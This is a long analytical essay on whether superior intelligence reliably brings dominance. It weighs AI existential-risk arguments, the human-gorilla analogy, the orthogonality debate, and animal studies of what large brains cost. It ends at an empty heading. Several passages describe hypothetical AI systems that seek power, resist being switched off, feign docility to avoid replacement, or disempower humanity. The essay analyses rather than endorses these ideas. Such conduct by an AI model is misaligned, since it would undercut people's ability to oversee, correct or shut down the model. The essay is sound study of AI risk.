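# Does superior intelligence reliably lead to competitive dominance over other agents?

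## What the claim says and where AI risk arguments use it

The claim that superior intelligence leads to dominance holds that an agent which learns, reasons and plans much better than its rivals will sooner or later control what happens to them. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, a company, an army or a computer program. The claim matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because even if engineers build systems far more intelligent than people, and those systems pursue goals that people oppose, that alone doesn't establish who would prevail. An argument that humans would lose must therefore include the premise that the more intelligent side tends to get its way.

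Writers on AI risk have long linked intelligence to power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* by calling the human brain "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe" and contrasting it with the teeth and claws of other animals. The *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told interviewers that superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every field) would be "something approaching absolute power".

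### The step in three arguments

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the plainest statement of the claim, in order to look for holes in it. The paper sets out what Grace took to be the standard argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. First, superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such systems could take control of the future from people. They might destroy humanity quickly, through superior technology and scheming or after a cycle of self-improvement. Or they might gradually gather power and resources, which come to them more readily than to humans "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". That clause states the claim this report examines, and the basic case offers no separate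 argument for it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) words the claim more carefully. The first of his six premises concerns systems that outperform the best humans on tasks "which when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system that excelled only at algebra and poetry would not qualify, however intelligent it was. Carlsmith therefore does not have to assume that intelligence in general confers power, because his premise covers only abilities that already do.

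The rewording does not remove all of the difficulty. Carlsmith concedes that his standard is imprecise and that the tasks which bring power change as society and technology change. A task that brings power to a person also may not bring it to a machine. A consultant is paid for planning winning strategies, but Grace points out that an AI system doing the same work would probably receive no wages, because the proceeds would go to its owners. Carlsmith allows for this by making success a separate premise. This premise, his fifth, is that the systems' pursuit of power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", because a system would need things like computing hardware, money, secrecy and either automated factories or human labour, and people could defend all of these. In April 2021 he estimated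 a probability of about 5% that the full argument would come true by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* outlines the argument. In chapter 3 they argue that superintelligent machines would pursue goals, in chapter 4 that no human would have intended those goals, and in chapter 5 that the machines would do better by taking resources people need to survive. In chapter 6, "We'd Lose", they argue that the machines could build their own infrastructure and rapidly make the world uninhabitable. The chapter also covers how an AI can threaten anyone while "stuck inside a computer", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*.

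All three arguments separate what a system would try to do from whether it would succeed. The claim about intelligence concerns only the ability to dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this distinction in another supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, with two generals on opposite sides of a war, who can be equally skilled and want opposite things.

Public debate often mixes the two questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests who discussed AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. One argument they found among the optimists is that AI lacks the drives that would motivate harm, because it is designed by people and not shaped by evolution. If that is right, people may be safe even from a system that could overpower them, so the argument does not affect the claim that intelligence leads to dominance.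 In the same collection, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive advantage. His argument does concern ability, but he disputes that a lead would last and leaves open what a lasting lead would do. The claim that intelligence produces dominance is a belief about cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues found that such beliefs accounted for 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk, compared with the 29% expected from how often speakers voiced them.

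Researchers have paid less attention to this claim than to whether AI systems would want power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) weighs the evidence for misalignment (AI systems acquiring goals that conflict with human ones) and for power-seeking, but sets aside whether power-seeking would disempower anyone. The absence of takeover attempts is also weak evidence about ability because, as Carlsmith notes, a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to make an attempt that would probably fail.

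### Intelligence, power and dominance

The claim is worth testing only if its terms are defined independently. Intelligence is how well an agent learns, reasons, predicts and plans, apart from what it already knows, what it owns and what others permit it to do. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that other agents would prefer to prevent. Competitive dominance is lasting control over rivals' resources or fate, which is more than surviving or winning one contest.

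An accountant at a small haulage firm may be much cleverer than its owner, catching mistakes he misses and predicting cash shortages months ahead. He can still dismiss her, but she has no such power over him. His power comes from his shares in the company, not his reasoning. If she talks him out of buying a lorry he wanted, she has won a contest. She would dominate only if she gained lasting control of the business, perhaps by buying him out or by becoming so necessary that he signs whatever she gives him. Intelligence would help her with either plan, but she may not want to run the firm, and how often clever accountants end up doing so is a question of fact.

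A popular alternative defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes its link to dominance true by definition rather than a question of fact. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave roughly this definition when someone asked him what intelligence was, and was told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepts that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the cleverest person who ever lived. The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose what happens despite active opposition. It then says that the conclusion needs no further argument, which is true only because the definition already contains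 the conclusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, instead splits intelligence into two concepts, capability and power.

Yudkowsky and Soares fall somewhere in between. They define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. A reviewer for the magazine *Reason*, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, since an economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection is only partly fair. Their example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that can drive almost any game towards checkmate but has no power beyond the board, so their definition leaves open whether skill at steering brings power. The phrase "steering the world" does cause a problem. If an agent's steering is measured by how much of the world ends up as the agent wanted, then money,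 armies and legal authority all count towards its intelligence, and Stalin again ranks among the most intelligent people. Carlsmith avoids this by defining "more intelligent" as better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly not as better at "achieving objectives".

Power is harder to define than intelligence. Carlsmith loosely defines it as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, which includes resources that nobody is contesting. Grace objects that "power" and "control" are both vague in this debate, and that writers wrongly treat control as zero-sum. Defining power by what others would prefer to prevent partly addresses her complaint, because it limits the claim to cases of real conflict. But it provides no way to measure control over something as large as the future.

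### Three versions of the claim

People who say that intelligence wins may mean quite different things by it. The differences lie in how much intelligence has to overcome:

- The weak version: other things equal, the more intelligent agent tends to do better in competition.
- The middle version: a large enough lead in intelligence makes up for ordinary disadvantages in numbers, resources or position.
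- The strong version: a large enough lead in intelligence wins almost whatever the other disadvantages are.

The weak version describes a tendency, so one loss by the more intelligent side does not undermine it. It would be in doubt if the more intelligent side did no better on average across a run of otherwise evenly matched competitions, or if better reasoning itself did harm in a common type of contest. Few people reject the weak version, and Grace, who doubts most of the rest, grants that intelligence helps in accruing power "all things equal".

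Evidence against the middle version would be cases where an agent with a big lead in intelligence regularly lost to a moderately larger, richer or better-placed rival. But because the lead only has to be "large enough", anyone can explain away a defeat by replying that the lead was too small. A fair test therefore requires fixing the size of the lead and of the handicap before looking at who won.

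This problem is worse for the strong version, because nobody has observed a contest with a lead as large as its defenders have in mind. Critics can still challenge it by finding barriers that extra intelligence does not lower. Grace discusses these under "headroom", the room for improvement above human performance. No machine can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly, and AI probably cannot forecast weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic. A defender can answer that a clever agent would avoid such contests. A barrier therefore counts against the strong version only if it blocks every practical route to power, or nearly every one.

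The two routes in Grace's reconstruction require different versions of the claim. The fast route, in which a newly built system quickly destroys humanity, requires the strong version, because the system starts without property, allies or legal standing and its opponents hold all the weapons. The slow route requires only the middle version, provided that the advantage persists. Grace separates two ideas. One is that an agent with more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow. The other is that an agent with more intelligence today will have the larger share tomorrow, even if its rival starts out with more of everything else. The slow route depends on the second idea, and she knows of no reason to believe it. But she probably overstates what the argument requires when she says it assumes that *any* difference in intelligence eventually beats any difference in other resources. "Far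 greater intelligence" is a large difference, and the middle version doesn't cover small ones.

Carlsmith's argument needs only the middle version of the claim, and in some scenarios a weaker one. He imagines that people have already deployed many AI systems because they are useful. He thinks humans' position would be tenuous if the most capable of these systems sought power in unintended ways while driving and controlling most scientific, technological and economic growth. By then the systems would hold many of the resources as well as the intelligence, so they would hardly be at a disadvantage.

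Yudkowsky and Soares need the strong version. "If anyone builds it" covers every builder and every set of precautions, including a cautious laboratory that confines its system and watches it closely, so their conclusion has to hold even when people have every advantage except intelligence. Evidence for the weak version therefore gives their book very little support. Most of Carlsmith's argument would still hold if there were evidence against the strong version.

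### Individuals, groups and species

The evidence comes from competition at several levels. It concerns whether cleverer people gain power over other people, whether groups with more cognitive ability (firms, armies, nations) prevail over other groups, and whether more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones. The answers can differ between levels for reasons that have little to do with how useful intelligence is.

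One reason is that the benefits of a person's intelligence spread to other people. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, writes that individual IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while his country, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Someone who looked only at inventors' wealth would conclude that intelligence barely matters. However, the national correlation doesn't show how much intelligence contributes to these outcomes, because rich countries also school and feed their children better, and part of the correlation may come from wealth raising test scores.

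The inference also fails in the other direction. Humans collectively outcompete other animals, but this does not show that a single clever human would, because people inherit knowledge that earlier generations built up. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We should not expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to match the output of an organisation that size. She allows an exception for work that depends on the single best mind. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten either, and the first machine to do so has surpassed all of humanity at that work.

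Grace also applies the basic case to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence. Carlsmith replies that a corporation is still limited by human abilities and guided in important ways by human values, and that neither would be true of a corporation without humans in it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about machines, but it does show that a group can be more capable than individuals without gaining control over them.

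An AI system can resemble agents at different levels. A single program bargaining with one customer resembles an individual, while thousands of copies working together are more like a firm or an army. Carlsmith thinks copies might coordinate and share information much better than human groups. He also warns that a system that outperforms the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, may still be less capable than the best human collectives with the best available technology. The total amount of thinking AI systems do may matter as much as how intelligent each one is. Grace estimates that a set of AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while a set as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

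## The argument from human dominance over other animals

Writers who expect a machine far more intelligent than people to beat them in a competition for control of the world often argue from a comparison with animals, because no one has observed such a competition. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) attributes humans' dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he argues that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine.

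Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the worry to a 1951 lecture in Manchester, where Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage.

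The argument has three premises:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A machine much more intelligent than humans would stand in the same relation to them.

If all three are true, humanity's fate would depend on what the machine did. The comparison also seems to support more than the weak version of the claim, because humans had disadvantages to overcome. A chimpanzee, for example, is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight.

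### How far human control extends

Humans clearly dominate other large mammals. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock account for more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. But mass is a poor measure of control, since cattle make up a good part of that 96% and few animals have less control over their own lives. A better test is whether one species can decide if another survives, and humans can decide that for gorillas, elephants and tigers.

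Humans rank far from first on other measures. Bacteria outweigh them many times over and have lasted for billions of years, and ants far outnumber them. Carlsmith notes that human control over other species still has limits, and people have failed to exterminate many pests they would like to be rid of. People have no policy towards most species, such as the thousands that make up plankton.

The first premise therefore holds for large animals that breed slowly and live on land people want, but it is doubtful for small animals that breed quickly. Humans breed slowly too, but more than eight billion of them live across almost all the habitable land on Earth. They might be harder for a machine to control than gorillas are for humans.

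### Whether intelligence explains the control

Technology, rather than intelligence, might explain human dominance. People can keep a gorilla in an enclosure because they have steel and tranquiliser guns, and an unarmed person would lose a fight with the animal. Bostrom responds to this point in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcript on Amara). He calls technology the proximate cause of human productivity and looks for an ultimate cause behind it. He compares Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He says their brains are basically the same, except that Witten's is somewhat larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom infers that the differences must be relatively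 minor. Yet they separate a species that uses broken-off branches from one that builds intercontinental missiles. He concludes that another significant change in whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

Human dominance over other animals is a good argument that something about the human brain was necessary for human power, but a weaker argument that more of the same thing would bring more power. Something can be necessary up to a certain amount without any more of it helping.

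Carlsmith, who finds the comparison with animals "suggestive, but far from airtight", raises a related difficulty. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. He also thinks it debatable whether intelligence is the best explanation of the control humans have, even when combined with accumulated culture and technology. One uneducated human without help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. Transpolitica's answer to how humans manage stronger animals is similarly mixed. It lists technology, strength of numbers and cunning, and only cunning is intelligence at work on the spot. (How much credit inherited culture deserves is a question for experiments and history, and a later section deals with it.)

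Some of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Carlsmith counts the abilities to communicate and cooperate as part of intelligence. Someone who doesn't could accept the same facts and still deny that intelligence explains human dominance.

The threshold proposal is a different factual account of how humans came to dominate other animals. A LessWrong post, *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, suggests that humans won because they were just intelligent enough to develop complex language, not because they were further up a scale of intelligence. Language let billions of people across space and time combine what they knew. Many people developed guns and metal cages through long trial and error, rather than working them out from first principles. The post even suggests that a chimpanzee might be intelligent enough for each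 separate step and lack only the language to pass it on. That is hard to believe of metallurgy, but the proposal requires only that crossing the threshold brought a gain that further intelligence would not repeat. An AI system would then have no comparable advantage over humans, who already have language.

If power rises steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should have a good deal of control over mice, and humans should have become dominant soon after their brains reached roughly their present form. If a threshold matters most, large differences in intelligence below it should bring little control, and dominance should come only after knowledge has had time to build up. The evidence fits the threshold account better. Chimpanzees have little control over mice, and Boudry and Friederich describe humans as having been dominant for at least several millennia, while the species is roughly 300,000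 years old. Hunters may have wiped out many large mammals well before then, which would make human dominance older but still leave a long delay.

Defenders of the gorilla argument can reasonably reply that language need not be the last threshold. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to copy and edit than brains, and that people can move information between them more easily. A surgeon needs years to pass on a skill to one student, and may not succeed, whereas an engineer can copy a trained program, with its skills intact, as often as the hardware allows. If better transmission of knowledge is what made humans dominant, another large improvement in transmission should worry people whether or not the machines are individually cleverer. However, this reply changes the argument, because the danger would then come from copying and sharing at least as much as from intelligence.

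The LessWrong post also suggests that extra intelligence may improve decisions only slightly, because the information needed to predict the outcome is often missing. A far more intelligent agent might choose a plan with a 48% chance of success where a human would choose one with a 45% chance. Even an edge this small can matter over many decisions. If each side makes 100 separate, equally important decisions at those odds, the more intelligent agent will have more successes about two times in three, leaving out ties. After 1,000 decisions each, it will be ahead about nine times in ten.

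*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* relies on this kind of accumulation. In its example, loosely based on the video game Dota 2, every extra 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so a player rated 14,000 who joins an otherwise even match among players rated 2,000 would win at odds of about 6,561 to 1. But a match starts with equal resources, and the loser can play again. An AI system trying to take power from people might be shut down after its first serious mistake, before its advantage could accumulate.

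### Reasoning from a single case

The third premise extends the human case to machines. Humans dominate a very large number of species, but these examples amount to roughly one observation for predicting what a different intelligent agent would do, because humans are the winner in every one. If something other than intelligence explains human success, it explains all of the examples.

Most other intelligent lineages are evidence against a reliable link between intelligence and dominance. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, apes had brains much larger than expected for mammals of their size long before humans appeared, in a trend that began many millions of years before the human genus. Yet only the human lineage gained control over the species around it, and today's other great apes survive in shrinking patches of forest. Elephants and dolphins also have large brains, and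 some crows make tools, but none of them decides the fate of other species. Killer whales, which are large dolphins, come closest because they hunt almost anything in the sea, but they don't control their prey's future the way a farmer controls a herd's.

These cases are compatible with the weak version, since crows may well do better than they would if they were less intelligent. But they count against the idea that control over other species grows in step with intelligence. A defender can reply that the other lineages lacked something else, such as hands for dolphins or complex language for apes. That is probably right, but it means intelligence produced dominance only in combination with other things, and a machine would need those things or substitutes for them. Current AI systems have language, but they would need robots or cooperative people to do the work of hands.

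The human example is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species with language and abstract thought can ask why it is dominant, so any species that asks will find that it is intelligent, whatever usually leads to dominance. Humans are therefore weaker evidence of how species usually become dominant than a dominant species picked at random would be.

Even if the human case were typical, the relation between humans and machines differs from the one between gorillas and humans. Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. Bostrom similarly concedes in *Superintelligence* that humans have one advantage because they make the first move. In his talk he asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, since they certainly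 had reasons to. He answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. That is part of the explanation, but the chimpanzees also had no idea what was coming, whereas people have been discussing the danger from AI since at least Turing's lecture. Whether they will use the warning well is uncertain, and Carlsmith treats the adequacy of human control over AI development as a separate question.

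Russell, who posed the gorilla problem, also gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "more intelligent than humans". He argues that a single scale of intelligence is useless for comparing AI systems because their abilities are so uneven. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Carlsmith replies to this kind of objection that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. This reply works for a system that is better than people at almost everything, but it is less helpful for one that is brilliant at engineering and poor at judging whom to trust. The gorilla comparison offers no guidance about that case, because humans are better than gorillas at nearly every mental task that matters for control.

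### Two meanings of intelligence

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals nearly guarantees the third premise. But a system could do very well across most environments and still fail in those that contain determined human opponents.

Changing the definition makes it an open question whether any particular AI system is intelligent. A program that proves theorems and writes software better than any person has great cognitive ability. The argument was supposed to show that such a program could also achieve its goals against the wishes of a government, but no test of theorem-proving settles whether it could.

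Russell's short version of the gorilla problem could be accused of equivocating, or using "intelligence" in different senses in different premises. He starts from the claim that "our intelligence gives us power over the world", predicts that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and then raises the problem of keeping power over them. Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want and do. The definitions differ mainly in that power involves possible opposition, so the step from intelligence to power is very short. But under this definition of intelligence, his prediction means that people will build machines better than humans at achieving objectives in the world, and his appeal to computers' speed, memory and input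 bandwidth doesn't establish that.

Bostrom makes a similar shift in his talk. He first discusses what brains can do. Later, in the Amara transcript, he asks the audience to think of intelligence as an optimization process that "steers the future into a particular set of configurations". He does this for a legitimate reason, to show that a very intelligent system need not have goals that people would find worthwhile. But evidence about brains is evidence about cognitive ability, which doesn't automatically imply skill at steering the future.

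In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different charge of equivocation against the wider case for existential risk. The first premise of that case, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They accept both premises, but they think each is true only for a different kind of intelligence. Escaping human control takes general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

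Müller and Cannon explain the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Existing game-playing programs resemble the soldier. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and use the money to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it could, it might give up the goal that made it dangerous.

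The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but he doubts that reflection would often change them. He gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, and would usually keep its old goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine promised to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, but it would still be doing so for the sake of paperclips.

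Häggström also rejects the suggestion that some thoughts are out of the machine's reach. It can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as a person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad, provided it doesn't affect the number of wins. He admits that this argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He doubts that all of this is true but doesn't rule it out, and he adds that an objective morality might not favour human survival.

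Häggström has the stronger argument about goals, at least for machines with a fixed final goal, because being able to think about a moral reason is different from being motivated by it. It is less clear whether real AI systems have goals as fixed as the paperclip machine's, and he concedes that his defence is partly circular because it assumes that such stable goals are possible.

Müller and Cannon dispute what a generally superintelligent machine would do, but they don't deny that it would be out of human control, so the gorilla argument could still hold even if they are right. Häggström's repair brings back the problem with definitions. He says that enough instrumental intelligence is just what the paperclip machine needs to succeed, because instrumental intelligence is by definition the ability to achieve goals. The machine's victory then follows from how it is described, and someone still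 has to show that a system with great cognitive ability would fit that description.

### Whether machines would compete with people

A machine able to dominate people would have reason to do so only if its goals conflicted with theirs. Humans and other animals came into conflict because natural selection favours creatures that protect themselves and gather resources, and these creatures often need the same land and food. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that AI has no such drives because it did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich discuss this argument and a reply from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argues that AI systems will go through natural selection after all. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems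 in a competitive market meet all three conditions, so he expects the selfish and ruthless ones to spread.

Boudry and Friederich answer that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they often kill or stop breeding from those that attack people. The key factor is who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. AI systems are therefore domesticated in the technical sense, but not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and begin to copy themselves without supervision.

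The domestication argument is a convincing reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the conflict that can arise because some things help with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich mention this source of conflict but set it aside as outside their paper's scope. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is "dead", so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing hardware and influence are also useful for many goals. Carlsmith argues that strategic agents which plan in suitable ways will by default have incentives to gain and keep power. He contrasts such agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

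This reply also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's own arguments. They argue that an AI system pretending to be docile in order to survive selection seems to require the selfishness that the pretense is meant to explain. But a system that cares only about some distant goal would have the same reason to pretend, because its developers might otherwise replace it with one that pursues something else.

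An incentive to acquire resources doesn't guarantee a struggle over them. Trade may take fewer resources than conquest, and greater ability makes trade and avoidance easier as well as conquest. A system with a modest goal may need only a few computers for an afternoon, which would give it little reason to fight anyone. But conflict doesn't require hostility. Few people wish gorillas any harm, yet gorillas lose their forest largely because people want the land, the timber and the minerals under it. A machine that needed land and electricity on a huge scale could threaten people in the same way.

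## What large brains cost and when they pay

Learning should help almost any animal whose surroundings change, yet most species learn only moderately well. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) lists three possible reasons: natural selection may not favour better learning, populations may lack the genetic variation that selection needs, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits. A general lack of variation is unlikely, because researchers have bred better learners from ordinary fruit flies in about fifteen generations and from wasps in ten. So for most animals, the drawbacks of extra learning ability probably outweigh the benefits.

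The weak version of the claim compares agents that differ only in intelligence, but animals rarely do. A brain that makes an animal more intelligent usually also makes it need more food and breed more slowly.

### Energy, growth and offspring

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses nearly 20% of energy intake, as Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues note in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016). The share is much higher in children. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's demand peaks at about age four or five, when it equals roughly 66% of the energy the body uses at rest. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at about that age.

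In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how human ancestors could fuel a large brain. Humans at rest use about as much energy as other mammals of their size would, so as the brain grew, some other organ must have used less. Aiello and Wheeler suggested the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is small in humans. A small gut is enough only if food is easy to digest. Scientific American's *Expensive Organs* describes the common version of the hypothesis, in which hunting or cooking gave people more energy from less food.

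If the hypothesis holds for mammals in general, species with larger brains should have smaller guts. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested this in 2011 with organ measurements from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They left body fat out of the comparison, since it varies a lot and uses little energy, and found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts. Larger-brained species did carry less fat. Brains and fat may be alternative ways of surviving a food shortage, since an animal can either use its intelligence to find food or live off its fat. Different species seem to get the energy for a large brain in different ways.

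Large-brained animals also take longer to grow up and so start breeding later. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) reports the differences among primates in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the species vary. If one species has a brain one standard deviation larger for its body than another's, it first breeds 0.6 standard deviations later and its birth rate is 0.5 standard deviations lower. Its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer, and Song and van Schaik doubt that this makes up for the lost births. They add that populations of the largest-brained primates could barely grow even if no animals died.

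### Breeding animals for learning and for brain size

Large-brained species differ from their relatives in many other ways, so comparisons between species cannot easily show which disadvantages come from the brain itself. Breeding experiments can show this more directly. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies taste two kinds of jelly, one containing bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both kinds without the quinine, and they bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste therefore left more descendants. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies bred this way were clearly better at learning. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was very scarce, larvae from these lines competed worse than larvae from ordinary lines. Nobody had trained the larvae, so the disadvantage came from having the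 ability to learn, whether or not they used it.

Adult flies face a similar trade-off. Flies from lines with improved learning live shorter lives. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% worse when young, although the difference disappeared with age.

Such trade-offs may appear only when researchers select strongly for a trait. Nepoux and colleagues looked for them in the natural variation among wild flies. They took twelve inbred lines from a Swiss population, crossed every line with every other, and measured short-term memory, growth on poor food and resistance to a bacterial infection. They found no genetic correlation between learning and the other traits. Twelve lines are too few to reveal a weak trade-off, and they were the survivors of about fifty, so the frailest combinations of genes may be missing. But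 a large, unavoidable trade-off would probably have shown up.

*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. Because nobody can weigh the brain of a living fish, they let each pair produce at least two clutches, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. They did this in three separate populations that each started with 75 pairs. By the fifth generation, the large-brained lines had brains 15.4% larger than the small-brained lines, relative to body size.

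Large-brained female guppies did better on a numerical learning test, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and 19% fewer young. The large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and the smaller guts didn't digest food any more efficiently. The result fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis better than the mammal data do. But in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello herself was wary of extending it beyond guppies and wanted the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

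Larger brains helped female guppies survive in streams with predators. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put large- and small-brained guppies together in six semi-natural streams with pike cichlids, natural predators of guppies, and counted the survivors weekly for five months. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no discernible difference to male survival.

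A rough calculation suggests that better survival might nearly make up for having fewer young. If a large-brained female has 19% fewer young but is 13.5% more likely to be alive to have them, she leaves about 0.81 × 1.135 = 0.92 times as many as a small-brained female. The two figures come from different experiments, and a fish that lives longer may produce extra broods, so large-brained females could leave either more or fewer young overall. In a stream without predators, a large-brained female would still have fewer young but would not gain this survival benefit.

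Some animals seem to evolve better learning with almost no loss in other traits. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a parasitoid wasp whose young feed on fly pupae. They taught females to associate either blue or yellow with finding a pupa, tested them a day later in a T-shaped maze, and bred from quick learners for ten generations. On a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 a perfect one, the average score rose from 23 to 34. These wasps were no smaller or leaner than wasps from four unselected lines, and they produced as many eggs and offspring.

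Liefting and colleagues did not quite rule out a disadvantage to learning quickly. The quick learners' risk of dying was 22% higher, a difference that chance could explain, but the margin of error runs from 12% lower to 69% higher. After another 22 generations without selection, these lines still learned better than ordinary wasps but worse than lines in which the researchers had kept up occasional selection. That slow decline suggests that good learners were at a slight disadvantage. The researchers suspect that the larger disadvantages of learning come from the time it takes, the mistakes an animal makes meanwhile, and the harm done by wrong lessons, rather than from demands on the body.

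### Slow learners among released pheasants

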